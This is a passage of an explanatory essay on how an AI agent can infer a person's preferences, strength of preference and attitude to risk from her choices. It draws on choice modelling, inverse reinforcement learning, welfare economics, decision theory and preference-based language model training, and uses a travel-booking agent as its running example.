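P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, and E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from it. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose the train is worth one unit more to Ana than the flight. She takes the train 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. An agent that uses this formula can allow for an occasional flight in her record, which would otherwise contradict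 her other choices.

The formula can describe either mistakes or sound choices made for reasons the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices, and find that both have arrived at essentially the same choice probabilities. In the economists' models, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random only because they know things the observer doesn't. So when Ana flies once in twenty trips, she may have slipped, or she may have had a good reason that day. The formula fits both explanations equally well, but an agent should correct a slip and respect a reason.

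Inferring preferences from choices can work as a forecasting tool on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Inference that assumes mistakes are random does much worse when people make the same mistake over and over. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Random mistakes should roughly cancel out over a year, so an agent that assumes the smoker's mistakes are random will conclude that the smoker strongly prefers to smoke. It will also correctly predict that the smoker will smoke again.

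### Building the mistakes into the model

Evans and colleagues instead modelled two sources of error, false beliefs and temptation. For temptation they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the wait grows. Suppose, for example, that a reward d days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d. Then $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (about 3.4 versus 3.2). Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

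The model infers the preferences of imaginary people from the routes they walk to lunch. A naive diner, who doesn't foresee her own change of mind, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. A sophisticated diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a route, the model calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise. For the naive diner, it infers either that her behaviour is very noisy or that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

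The researchers then compared the program's inferences with people's:

- In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of these routes after two earlier trips that suggested the diner preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations on which she had given in to temptation or avoided it.
- In the second, 31 people explained the naive route and 40 the sophisticated one, without the earlier trips and without knowing what the diner believed. They often suggested false beliefs, for instance that she had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.
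- In the third, 50 people saw a diner choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too, with a margin of error of 7 points. A version of the program without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

The third result is weaker than it looks, since its 7-point margin of error includes an even split, but it does suggest that people don't just count choices. All the experiments tested whether the program agreed with onlookers. They couldn't test whether it had found what the diner wanted, because the diner was fictional. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

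The method also needs someone to list the possible biases in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that the list will miss some, and suggest a more general principle called resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits are an example. If Ana carefully compared trains and flights once and has booked the train ever since, she has saved herself some planning, and her later tickets add little evidence about her preferences beyond the first. An agent that reasoned this way would give more weight to choices Ana had thought about for longer.

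Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If so, it does so by adding the normative assumption that people are trying to do well with what they have. This is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann thought a similar idea extremely difficult to apply in practice.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

The harm from a wrong assumption depends on what is wrong with it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a mild case.

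That paper shows that an agent which misjudges only how randomly a person chooses will still infer her utilities correctly, except for their scale. In the Boltzmann formula, β only multiplies utility, so if Ana is twice as reliable as her agent assumes, the agent will infer differences twice as large as the real ones but still rank her options correctly. The method needs some randomness in her choices. If Ana takes the train every time, a larger gap in utility between train and flight always fits her record better, so her choices put no upper limit on the gap.

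Other errors are more serious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that an agent with an incorrect model of how someone behaves will almost always infer an incorrect reward function. That function might still be close enough to be useful, but there is no general guarantee. A 2023 proof shows that when actions vary continuously, as with how hard to press a brake, arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

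*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes using examples to learn how behaviour relates to reward, so that nobody has to write down a model of human error. But someone still has to supply the rewards for those examples, and so decides which behaviour counts as a mistake. Most work has not gone this far, and researchers in the two fields that Rawat and Rust survey still generally assume that people maximise expected reward, given what they believe.

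### Counting only the choices that never conflict

Welfare economists have tried to avoid modelling mistakes altogether. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. They hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, and do not claim that this rule uncovers what she really wants. Where choices conflict, they think an economist should accept that there is no clear answer.

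The rule depends on distinguishing the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not affect anyone's judgement of the result, such as when a person chooses or which option is the default. To tell the two apart, they ask what would change if someone else made the decision. If an agent picks a red car for Ana, the car is still red but was no longer "chosen by Ana on the night before", so the colour is part of the option and the timing of her choice is an ancillary condition.

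Suppose that when Ana books a week ahead, she always ranks the train first, the coach second and the flight last. The table shows what the rule allows her agent to conclude, depending on how she chooses when she books late at night:

| Her order late at night | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|
| Train, coach, flight | Train above coach, train above flight, coach above flight |
| Train, flight, coach | Train above coach, train above flight |
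| Flight, train, coach | Train above coach |
| Flight, coach, train | Nothing |

The remaining comparisons never form a cycle, and any rule that makes more comparisons must sometimes overrule a choice. But this rule ignores how often Ana chooses each option. If she flies once in a hundred trips, the rule can't rank the train against the flight, even if she booked that flight by tapping the wrong button. Bernheim and Rangel show that when departures from consistency are minor, ignoring them gives approximately the right answer. They concede that if inconsistency is widespread enough, choice may be "essentially useless" as a guide.

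In that case they suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but it is hard to decide which ones those are. One could discount Ana's late-night bookings because she was tired, or the early ones because she had forgotten how long the train takes. Bernheim and Rangel say of a similar conflict that the choices themselves cannot settle it.

The rule also cannot correct a mistake that someone makes every time. If the smoker never turns down a cigarette, the rule implies that smoking is better for him than not smoking. And it assumes we know what a person would choose from every finite menu, whereas an agent has seen only a few of these choices.

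### Clicks and what people say they want

Online platforms have far more choice data than any booking agent, and they often treat a click or a longer visit as a sign that someone wants more of the same. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, when the guest who emptied it may have hoped the host would take it away.

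In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay. The deliberate side also decides whether to visit at all, allowing for the time the impulsive side will probably waste. The expected utility S and the expected number of items T in a visit are:

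S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. The chance that the deliberate side is still interested after each item is q, and the chance that the impulsive side carries on regardless is p. The first part of each formula covers the time until the deliberate side loses interest, and the second covers the time after that, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item.

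With v = 2 and W = 1, a platform could double the length of visits in two ways:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The platform sees only the number of items, so it cannot tell the last two rows apart. If it then makes its content any harder to stop watching, the user will go from making their longest visits to not visiting at all. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from how it interprets their behaviour. Compelling content is not always bad for people, since what appeals to impulse may also be more valuable, up to a point.

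Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether something like this happens on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, and collected for each user the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

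Overall, readers rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks the tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37). Across all topics, its selection contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

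In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had seen by whether the person wanted more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So some of the bias towards one's own side seems deliberate, and asking people what they want will not remove it. The study is limited because its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and because rating tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling past them.

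These ratings show that engagement and stated preferences differ, but they don't establish which one an agent should follow. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's actual ones, and acknowledge that this is a perspective they have adopted. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. For them, a calm answer to a survey might be less reliable evidence than their engagement. An agent could ask its principal which of her choices she wants it to learn from, but her answer would also be a stated preference.

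Franklin and colleagues add that behaviour also shapes preferences. People can come to like what they already do, and recommendations affect what they do. If Ana's agent books the train for the next two years, she may grow fond of trains, or just stop thinking about flights. Her record will then look more consistent than before, but her agent will have made many of the choices in it.

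## What a ranking omits about strength of preference and risk

Suppose Ana's agent has her ranking right, with the train first, the flight second and the coach last. One Friday the train is full. The agent can book the last seat on the flight or put Ana on the waiting list for the train, which gives her an even chance of a seat. If she doesn't get one, the flight will no longer be available and she will have to take the coach.

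People usually evaluate a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Both rows of this table represent Ana's ranking, but the booking with the highest expected utility differs between them.

| Train | Flight | Coach | Expected utility of the waiting list | Better booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Flight |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Waiting list |

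A ranking stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the utilities, since only their order matters. Comparisons of expected utility are guaranteed to stay the same only if the agent multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number and adds a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Lowering the flight from 9 to 1 keeps the ranking but is not a change of this kind. Ana should then join the waiting list if her chance of a seat is above 10%, whereas before it had to be above 90%.

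A ranking is all the agent needs when it knows what each option will lead to, the ranking covers those options, and choosing one doesn't use up anything Ana needs for something else. A ranking is also enough for a few gambles. If the alternative is the coach, a 60% chance of the train is better than a 50% chance, however much she prefers the train. Any gamble between the train and the flight is also better than the coach.

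### Trade-offs between tasks

Strength of preference can matter even when nothing is uncertain. Say Ana has 50 left in her travel budget, enough for either a flight instead of the coach or a quiet hotel instead of a noisy one. She prefers the flight to the coach and the quiet hotel to the noisy one, but the agent can't tell from those two rankings which upgrade to buy.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a version of this for language model training. Developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of its answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, though the first is clearly better to release. According to their theorem, no training method using only such comparisons can select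 the best available model for every possible preference, however many comparisons it has.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and Model 2 to the second. Suppose two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would fill in every comparison identically, so a training method would receive the same data from both and return the same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

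The preference in this theorem belongs to a single developer choosing between models, so the problem doesn't depend on people disagreeing. This makes the theorem easy to apply to an agent with one principal, with travel and hotels in place of the prompts and ways of spending the 50 in place of the models. The argument applies only when tasks compete, since an agent that can afford both upgrades will buy both. Tasks seem to compete in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on comparisons, and the model ended up worse on 27% of them.

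Even if Ana's agent knows how strongly she feels about the options within each task, it needs a common unit to compare them across tasks. She could tell it that the flight is nine-tenths of the way from the coach to the train in value to her, and give equally exact answers about hotels, but it still couldn't compare a better journey with a better night's sleep.

An ordinary ranking can provide the missing comparison if it ranks whole plans. The agent could ask Ana whether she would rather fly and sleep badly or take the coach and sleep well. The theorem leaves out such questions because they are hard to ask about language models. Whitfill and Slocum think a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots she prefers. The questions are easier to ask about one weekend away, but the number of plans grows fast, with ten tasks of two options each making 1,024 plans.

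### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common unit. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 judgments. For each pair of responses, the labellers stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse. This took about 6–10% longer than just picking the better response. One labeller valued getting a proper list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error at 6.34, while a slightly fuller definition of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

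Developers more often infer strength of preference from how reliably people choose one response over another. The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. It gives a logistic curve, so a response that wins more reliably must have a larger lead in score. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model would treat fixing an obvious spelling mistake as being as important as replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice, because nearly everyone prefers the better version in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people prefer one response to the other.

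The labellers' amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic curve, and Whitfill and Slocum count this against Bradley–Terry. This is a weak test, because the model's curve gives the chance of each choice between two given responses and doesn't imply anything about how many large and small improvements a dataset contains. Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. The model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error, which shows that the amounts are more than noise, though a model trained on amounts ought to be better at predicting them.

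A more useful experiment asked labellers which of two whole models they preferred, and kept the task manageable by letting the models differ on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices, so the choices alone were usually enough. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33% (ties counted as correct for both). These results call for some caution because Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

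Researchers trained one version of a full chatbot on rankings and another on the amounts labellers said their preferences were worth. Both versions gave the preferred response about equally often. The version trained on amounts did better when each case was weighted by the labeller's stated price, scoring 56.7% against 52.8%, but worse on questions of style. Training on amounts had traded some small improvements for more of the large ones.

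All of this assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. Suppose instead that Ana has 100 left this month, and that the value to her of the money she has left is the square root of the amount. She would pay 19 for an improvement worth one unit of utility, since that lowers the value of her remaining money from 10 to 9. For an improvement worth five units she would pay 75, which lowers it from 10 to 5. The second improvement is worth five times as much to her as the first, but she would pay less than four times as much for it. Judging the strength of her preferences by what she would pay is therefore an error, which hardly matters for coffee and tea but could matter a great deal for surgery.

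Prices are also hard to compare between people, because a rich labeller may name high prices for everything. Whitfill and Slocum correct for wealth by dividing each labeller's prices by how much they vary, but this also hides any real difference in how much people care. An agent with one principal doesn't have this problem.

Whitfill and Slocum relied on imaginary payments, citing earlier evidence that stated and real payments are usually similar, but Ana's agent can use real ones. If she once took the train when it cost 30 more than the flight, and she knew both prices, the train was worth at least 30 more to her. Her tickets therefore contain some information about strength of preference, which the agent loses if it reduces them to a ranking. They don't show the most extra she would pay to take the train instead of the flight, or what she would pay to avoid the coach.

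### Measuring preference with gambles

Suppose Ana would pay 90 to fly instead of taking the coach, and another 10 to take the train instead of flying. Utilities of 10 for the train, 9 for the flight and 0 for the coach seem right for her. If joining the waiting list gives her a 92% chance of the train and otherwise leaves her with the coach, its expected utility is 9.2, slightly more than the flight's 9. Ana might still refuse to risk eight hours on a coach for such a small gain.

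The agent could ask Ana about the gamble itself. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The agent assigns the train a utility of 10 and the coach 0, then raises the chance of a train seat until Ana finds the waiting list exactly as good as the flight. If that happens at 90%, the flight has a utility of 9.

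For these numbers to predict her other choices, her preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that gives X or Z to one that gives Y or Z with the same probabilities.

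By the theorem, a person satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, so the ratio of one difference in utility to another has a definite value.

Independence is the main assumption that lets the agent choose between gambles it has never asked Ana about. Suppose it must choose between a 50% chance of the flight and a 40% chance of the train, with the coach as the alternative in every gamble here. Ana finds the flight exactly as good as a 90% chance of the train. By independence, the agent can substitute that gamble for the flight, so a 50% chance of the flight is as good to her as a 45% chance of the train. That is better than a 40% chance, so the agent should take the chance of the flight.

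It is less clear what the resulting numbers measure. If Ana is indifferent at 90%, she may think the flight is nearly as good as the train, or she may put it halfway between the train and the coach and dislike gambling. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example in which a patient chooses between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years. Someone who values every year equally might still take the certain loss, and it seems odd to call that irrational.

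Economists can fit this patient into expected utility theory by giving her a curved utility function, but its numbers then combine how much she values the years with how she feels about risk. Economists can use these numbers to predict her choices between treatments, but they are the wrong numbers for a trade-off that involves no risk, such as the one between Ana's flight and her quiet hotel.

### The Allais choices

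Many people's choices do not fit any utility function of this kind, curved or not. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people choose A and D, as Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, report. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B then means that

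u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅.

Choosing D over C means 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁, which is the opposite. In both pairs, the second bet gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% is the same for both bets in a pair, so by independence it should not affect the choice.

An agent that measured someone's utilities by offering her a certain prize, as in A, would therefore mispredict what she does when every option is a gamble. Some defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes aren't the same, because ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than losing a bet she expected to lose. If so, the agent has to know about that feeling as well as the prizes.

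Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory on which people who choose A and D can be perfectly rational. She separates how much someone values outcomes from how much weight she gives to the better ones. Her example is a person deciding whether to leave a dull job, with a utility of 4, for a start-up that could turn out in four ways. The start-up guarantees at least 1 unit and may add more:

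| Possible benefit | Chance of getting it | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| The first 1 unit | 100% | 1 |
| 3 units more | 80% | 0.64 |
| Another 2 units | 30% | 0.09 |
| Another 1 unit | 1% | 0.0001 |

Multiplying each benefit by its chance and adding the results gives the start-up a value of 4.01, just enough to justify leaving. Buchak lets people turn the chances into different weights, using a rule she calls a risk function. The cautious person in the table squares each chance, which reduces the start-up's value to about 3.1, so she stays. Somebody more adventurous, who takes the square root instead, would value it at 4.88.

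Squaring the chances can also explain why someone would choose A over B and D over C in Allais's bets. If she values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, A has a value of 1 and B 0.990, while C has a value of 0.012 and D 0.020. On this theory, an agent that knows how much Ana values every outcome, and how likely each one is, still needs her risk function before it can choose for her.

### One trip or a hundred

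People's attitudes to a single risk are often inconsistent with their attitudes to a long series of the same risk. Suppose a refundable ticket costs 120 and a non-refundable one costs 90, and Ana has to cancel one trip in ten. The cheaper ticket saves her 30 if she travels and loses her 90 if she cancels, so it saves her 18 on average. On any one trip she may sensibly prefer the refundable ticket. Over a hundred trips, the cheaper tickets would save her about 1,800, and she would lose money only if she cancelled more than 25 times. Almost anyone deciding about all hundred at once would buy the cheaper tickets.

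Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1963 that both attitudes are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Suppose Ana would want a refundable ticket for her last trip however much she had saved or lost on the others. Then she should prefer 99 cheap tickets and a refundable one to 100 cheap ones. The same reasoning applies to each earlier trip in turn, so she should want refundable tickets for all 100.

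Ana's record would contain a hundred refundable tickets if she had booked trip by trip, but a hundred cheap ones if she had set a policy in January. Her agent would infer from the refundable tickets that she is very cautious.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma discusses systems that make similar choices for many people. In her example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue, and that many would.

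Now suppose a designer has to decide a hundred such cases in advance, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that playing safe is now unreasonable, though the only change is that one decision covers all the rescues.

The moral proxy problem arises because an artificial agent can stand in either for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, such as its user, or for whoever controls many copies of it, such as a designer or regulator. The user may want caution, while the designer has good reason to ignore the risk in each case and maximise the average outcome across all copies. Both are being consistent, because they face different decisions, but the agent can't follow both.

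Developers usually specify an objective and train the agent to achieve as much of it as possible on average. Thoma observes that this gives the agent the designer's attitude to risk, although few developers present it as a choice. If agents should represent their users instead, she thinks users might need a setting for how much risk the agent takes.

Thoma gives two main arguments for the user's side. Reasonable people differ about risk, so a company or government should perhaps leave such choices to them. It also seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a decision that makes sense only as one of thousands. The argument for the designers' side is that they decide thousands of cases at once, and acting as cautious users would wish would almost certainly make the overall result worse. Thoma doesn't think the answer is obvious, and suspects that it depends on the context.

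The designer's argument is weaker for a travel agent than for a rescue service. Thoma's hundred rescues are independent of one another, but one rail strike could put every user of the same travel agent on the coach. The rescue totals also count lives, which matter equally whoever is saved. If a company puts ten thousand travellers on waiting lists, their journeys may well be better on average, but those who end up on the coach do not benefit. Thoma notes that a cautious user would not endorse having her agent's attitude to risk overruled in this way.

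However, the combined gains and losses from Ana's refundable tickets all fall to her. Thoma allows that people who face the same small risk very often may have reason to treat it as a designer would. An agent could show Ana what refundable tickets have cost her over the past year and ask whether she wants to keep buying them. The yearly total is irrelevant to a risk she will face once, such as the waiting list before her sister's wedding.

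### When the agent doesn't know how much risk to take

An agent that has just met Ana has no record of how she handles risk. Buchak considers a similar case in which one person chooses for another. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that the acquaintance could reasonably choose either for himself, but that someone choosing for him should use ice.

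Buchak's rule is to assume that the other person has the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Never leaving home for fear of an accident would not be reasonable. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, one should apply heat after all. If we know what risks the person would take, Buchak thinks we should choose as they would.

Buchak contrasts the decision about heat with buying him ice cream when we don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla. There is no default flavour, and learning that most people like chocolate is a good reason to buy it. But if a sizeable minority would refuse the heat, learning that most people would risk it is not a good enough reason to apply it. So an agent could use the preferences of similar customers to fill gaps in Ana's record about her taste in hotels, but on Buchak's view it should not do so for her attitude to risk.

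Buchak's defence of this difference is that nobody could reasonably fault us for being too careful with someone else's interests.

A financial planner who is more cautious than her client protects him from losses but also deprives him of a chance at gains he wanted, and he can fairly complain about that. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that ranking complaints about losses above complaints about missed gains already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

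Caution can also be the wrong default when every safe option is bad. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that we may sometimes take a risk for another person even when it lowers the expected result, and that this is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes her cases as gambles that might lift somebody above the threshold of a minimally decent life.

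Buchak has also defended caution by comparing a person's possible futures to different people and arguing that the worst-off future deserves special concern. Thoma points out that this argument seems to apply equally when we know the person likes taking risks, which conflicts with Buchak's rule that we should then choose as he would. Buchak (2026) develops the comparison into a single framework for both situations.

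Whether an agent should copy a person's known attitude to risk depends partly on why she has it. Suppose Ana would have booked the flight, but her agent gambles on the waiting list for the train and gets her a seat. If she is cautious only as a way of getting good journeys, she has lost nothing she cares about. If she minds having chances taken with her plans, she has lost something even though she got the seat. Thoma finds the case for copying her attitude much clearer if she minds. A cautious person might even prefer a more daring agent, and the agent can ask her whether she does.

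People who choose for others don't follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others had little relation to what they predicted those others would choose. They were sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less.

### Matching people to risk profiles

Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, compare two designs for an agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk and users pick from a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a proxy suits an assistant that writes e-mails in someone's name, but they generally favour off-the-shelf tools, partly because developers can then rule out reckless settings.

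Their model is the menu of pension funds that many American employers offer. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way would have been 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. A customer can understand those figures without knowing what a risk function is. The menu has no option to put everything into shares.

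The other reason for a menu is that attitudes to risk are hard to measure. In experiments by Holt and Laury, people were more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only when the money was real. Which of two people appears more cautious can also depend on the method of measurement. An agent that asked Ana many questions about imaginary lotteries could end up with a precise estimate that does not predict what she does.

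Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent first ask its user how willing she is to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, answers to this question predicted people's behavior fairly reliably, including in experiments with real payoffs. The agent would use the answer to put its user in one of five broad classes, then adjust separately for each area of life. It would not apply what it learned about her investments to her health, since people who take risks in one area are often careful in another.

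They also suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell its user how likely that result had been and ask whether she still wants it to take such risks. This would show her the risk when she is paying attention. But an agent that asked only after bad results would probably become too cautious, so it should also ask after some good ones.

They illustrate the five classes with how early people get to the airport for an international flight, from six hours for the most cautious to one hour for the least. They also discuss an objection that makes arrival time a doubtful measure of caution. If Pat arrives three hours early and Matt only one, Pat may be more cautious, or she may mind waiting less or mind missing the flight more. An agent that classed her as cautious might start buying her refundable tickets, even if she came early only because she likes having a long breakfast at the airport.

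## Why the reasons behind a ranking matter in new situations

Pat's agent could go wrong because it had a record of when she got to the airport but not why. Ana's agent likewise has a record of her five train journeys but not her reasons for taking the train. She may be afraid of flying, want to keep her emissions low, or need a desk to work at. The trains met all three needs and the flights met none, so any one of these reasons would have led her to buy the same five tickets.

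Now suppose the agent has to book two trips on routes without trains. On the first, Ana can take a coach without desks or a flight with them. On the second, she can hire a petrol car or take a flight that uses low-emission fuel and pollutes less than the car, and she can't work on either. For each trip, the two options have the same price and journey time.

| Why she took the train | Coach without a desk or flight with one | Hired car or flight on low-emission fuel |
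|---|---|---|
| She fears flying | Coach | Car |
| She wants low emissions | Coach | Flight |
| She needs a desk | Flight | Either |

An agent that knows only Ana's ranking might guess that she dislikes flights in general, and book the coach and the car. Both bookings are right if she is afraid of flying. If she cares about emissions or having a desk instead, one of them is wrong.

### How reasons produce a ranking

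Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, work out how a ranking can come from reasons. A motivating reason, for them, is something that can affect how a person ranks the options it is true of, such as "it has a desk". They write M for the set of reasons that move her at a given time. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks combinations of reasons. She likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when

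{reasons in M true of x} ≥ {reasons in M true of y}

If Ana both fears flying and needs a desk, her choice between the coach and the flight depends on whether she cares more about avoiding flying or having a desk. An agent that knows only her two reasons, and not which matters more to her, cannot tell which trip to book.

The theory rests on two axioms:

- If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the person is indifferent between them.
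- If a new reason starts to move her but is true of neither option, her preference between those two options stays the same.

Dietrich and List prove that a person satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates all her rankings, including the ones she would have if different reasons motivated her. This lets an agent predict how her ranking will change when her reasons change.

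The simplest weighing relation gives each reason a number and adds them up. Suppose avoiding a flight is worth 3 to Ana, low emissions 2 and a desk 4. Then she gets over her fear of flying, so avoiding a flight drops out of M and the other two reasons stay unchanged.

| Option | Score while she fears flying | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 9 | 6 |
| Ordinary flight | 0 | 0 |
| Coach without a desk | 5 | 2 |
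| Flight with a desk | 4 | 4 |
| Hired car | 3 | 0 |
| Flight on low-emission fuel | 2 | 2 |

At first the agent should book the coach and the car, and afterwards it should book the flight both times. She takes the train over an ordinary flight both before and after the change, so the agent couldn't detect the change from her usual journeys. All it can infer about the three weights from the five tickets is that together they were worth more to her than the money she would have saved by flying.

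Reasons don't always add together this simply. For example, a desk may matter to Ana only on journeys long enough to get some work done. The general theory allows for such cases.

Dietrich and List raise an apparent counterexample to their second axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then he starts to care whether there is Bordeaux with dinner, which makes him more sophisticated about food in general, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so under the axiom his preference should not have changed. They reply that a further reason, "the food is sophisticated", must have started to motivate him at the same time. That is plausible here, but one could give the same reply to any counterexample, so the axiom rules out little unless someone specifies in advance which reasons motivate the person.

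They also show that a person can weigh reasons in a circle. Suppose a buyer is choosing among three cars: one fast and big, one fast and green, and one big and green. Speed matters more to her than size when she thinks only about those two, size matters more than greenness when she thinks only about those, and greenness matters more than speed when she thinks only about those. Each time, her ranking of the three cars is consistent. So if an agent learns that Ana puts desks above emissions on one occasion, and emissions above her fear of flying on another, it can't conclude that she puts desks above her fear. The circle becomes impossible only if the market also contains cars with just one of the attractions and cars with none, because someone moved by all three reasons would then have to rank every combination at once.

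### Predicting a choice among new options

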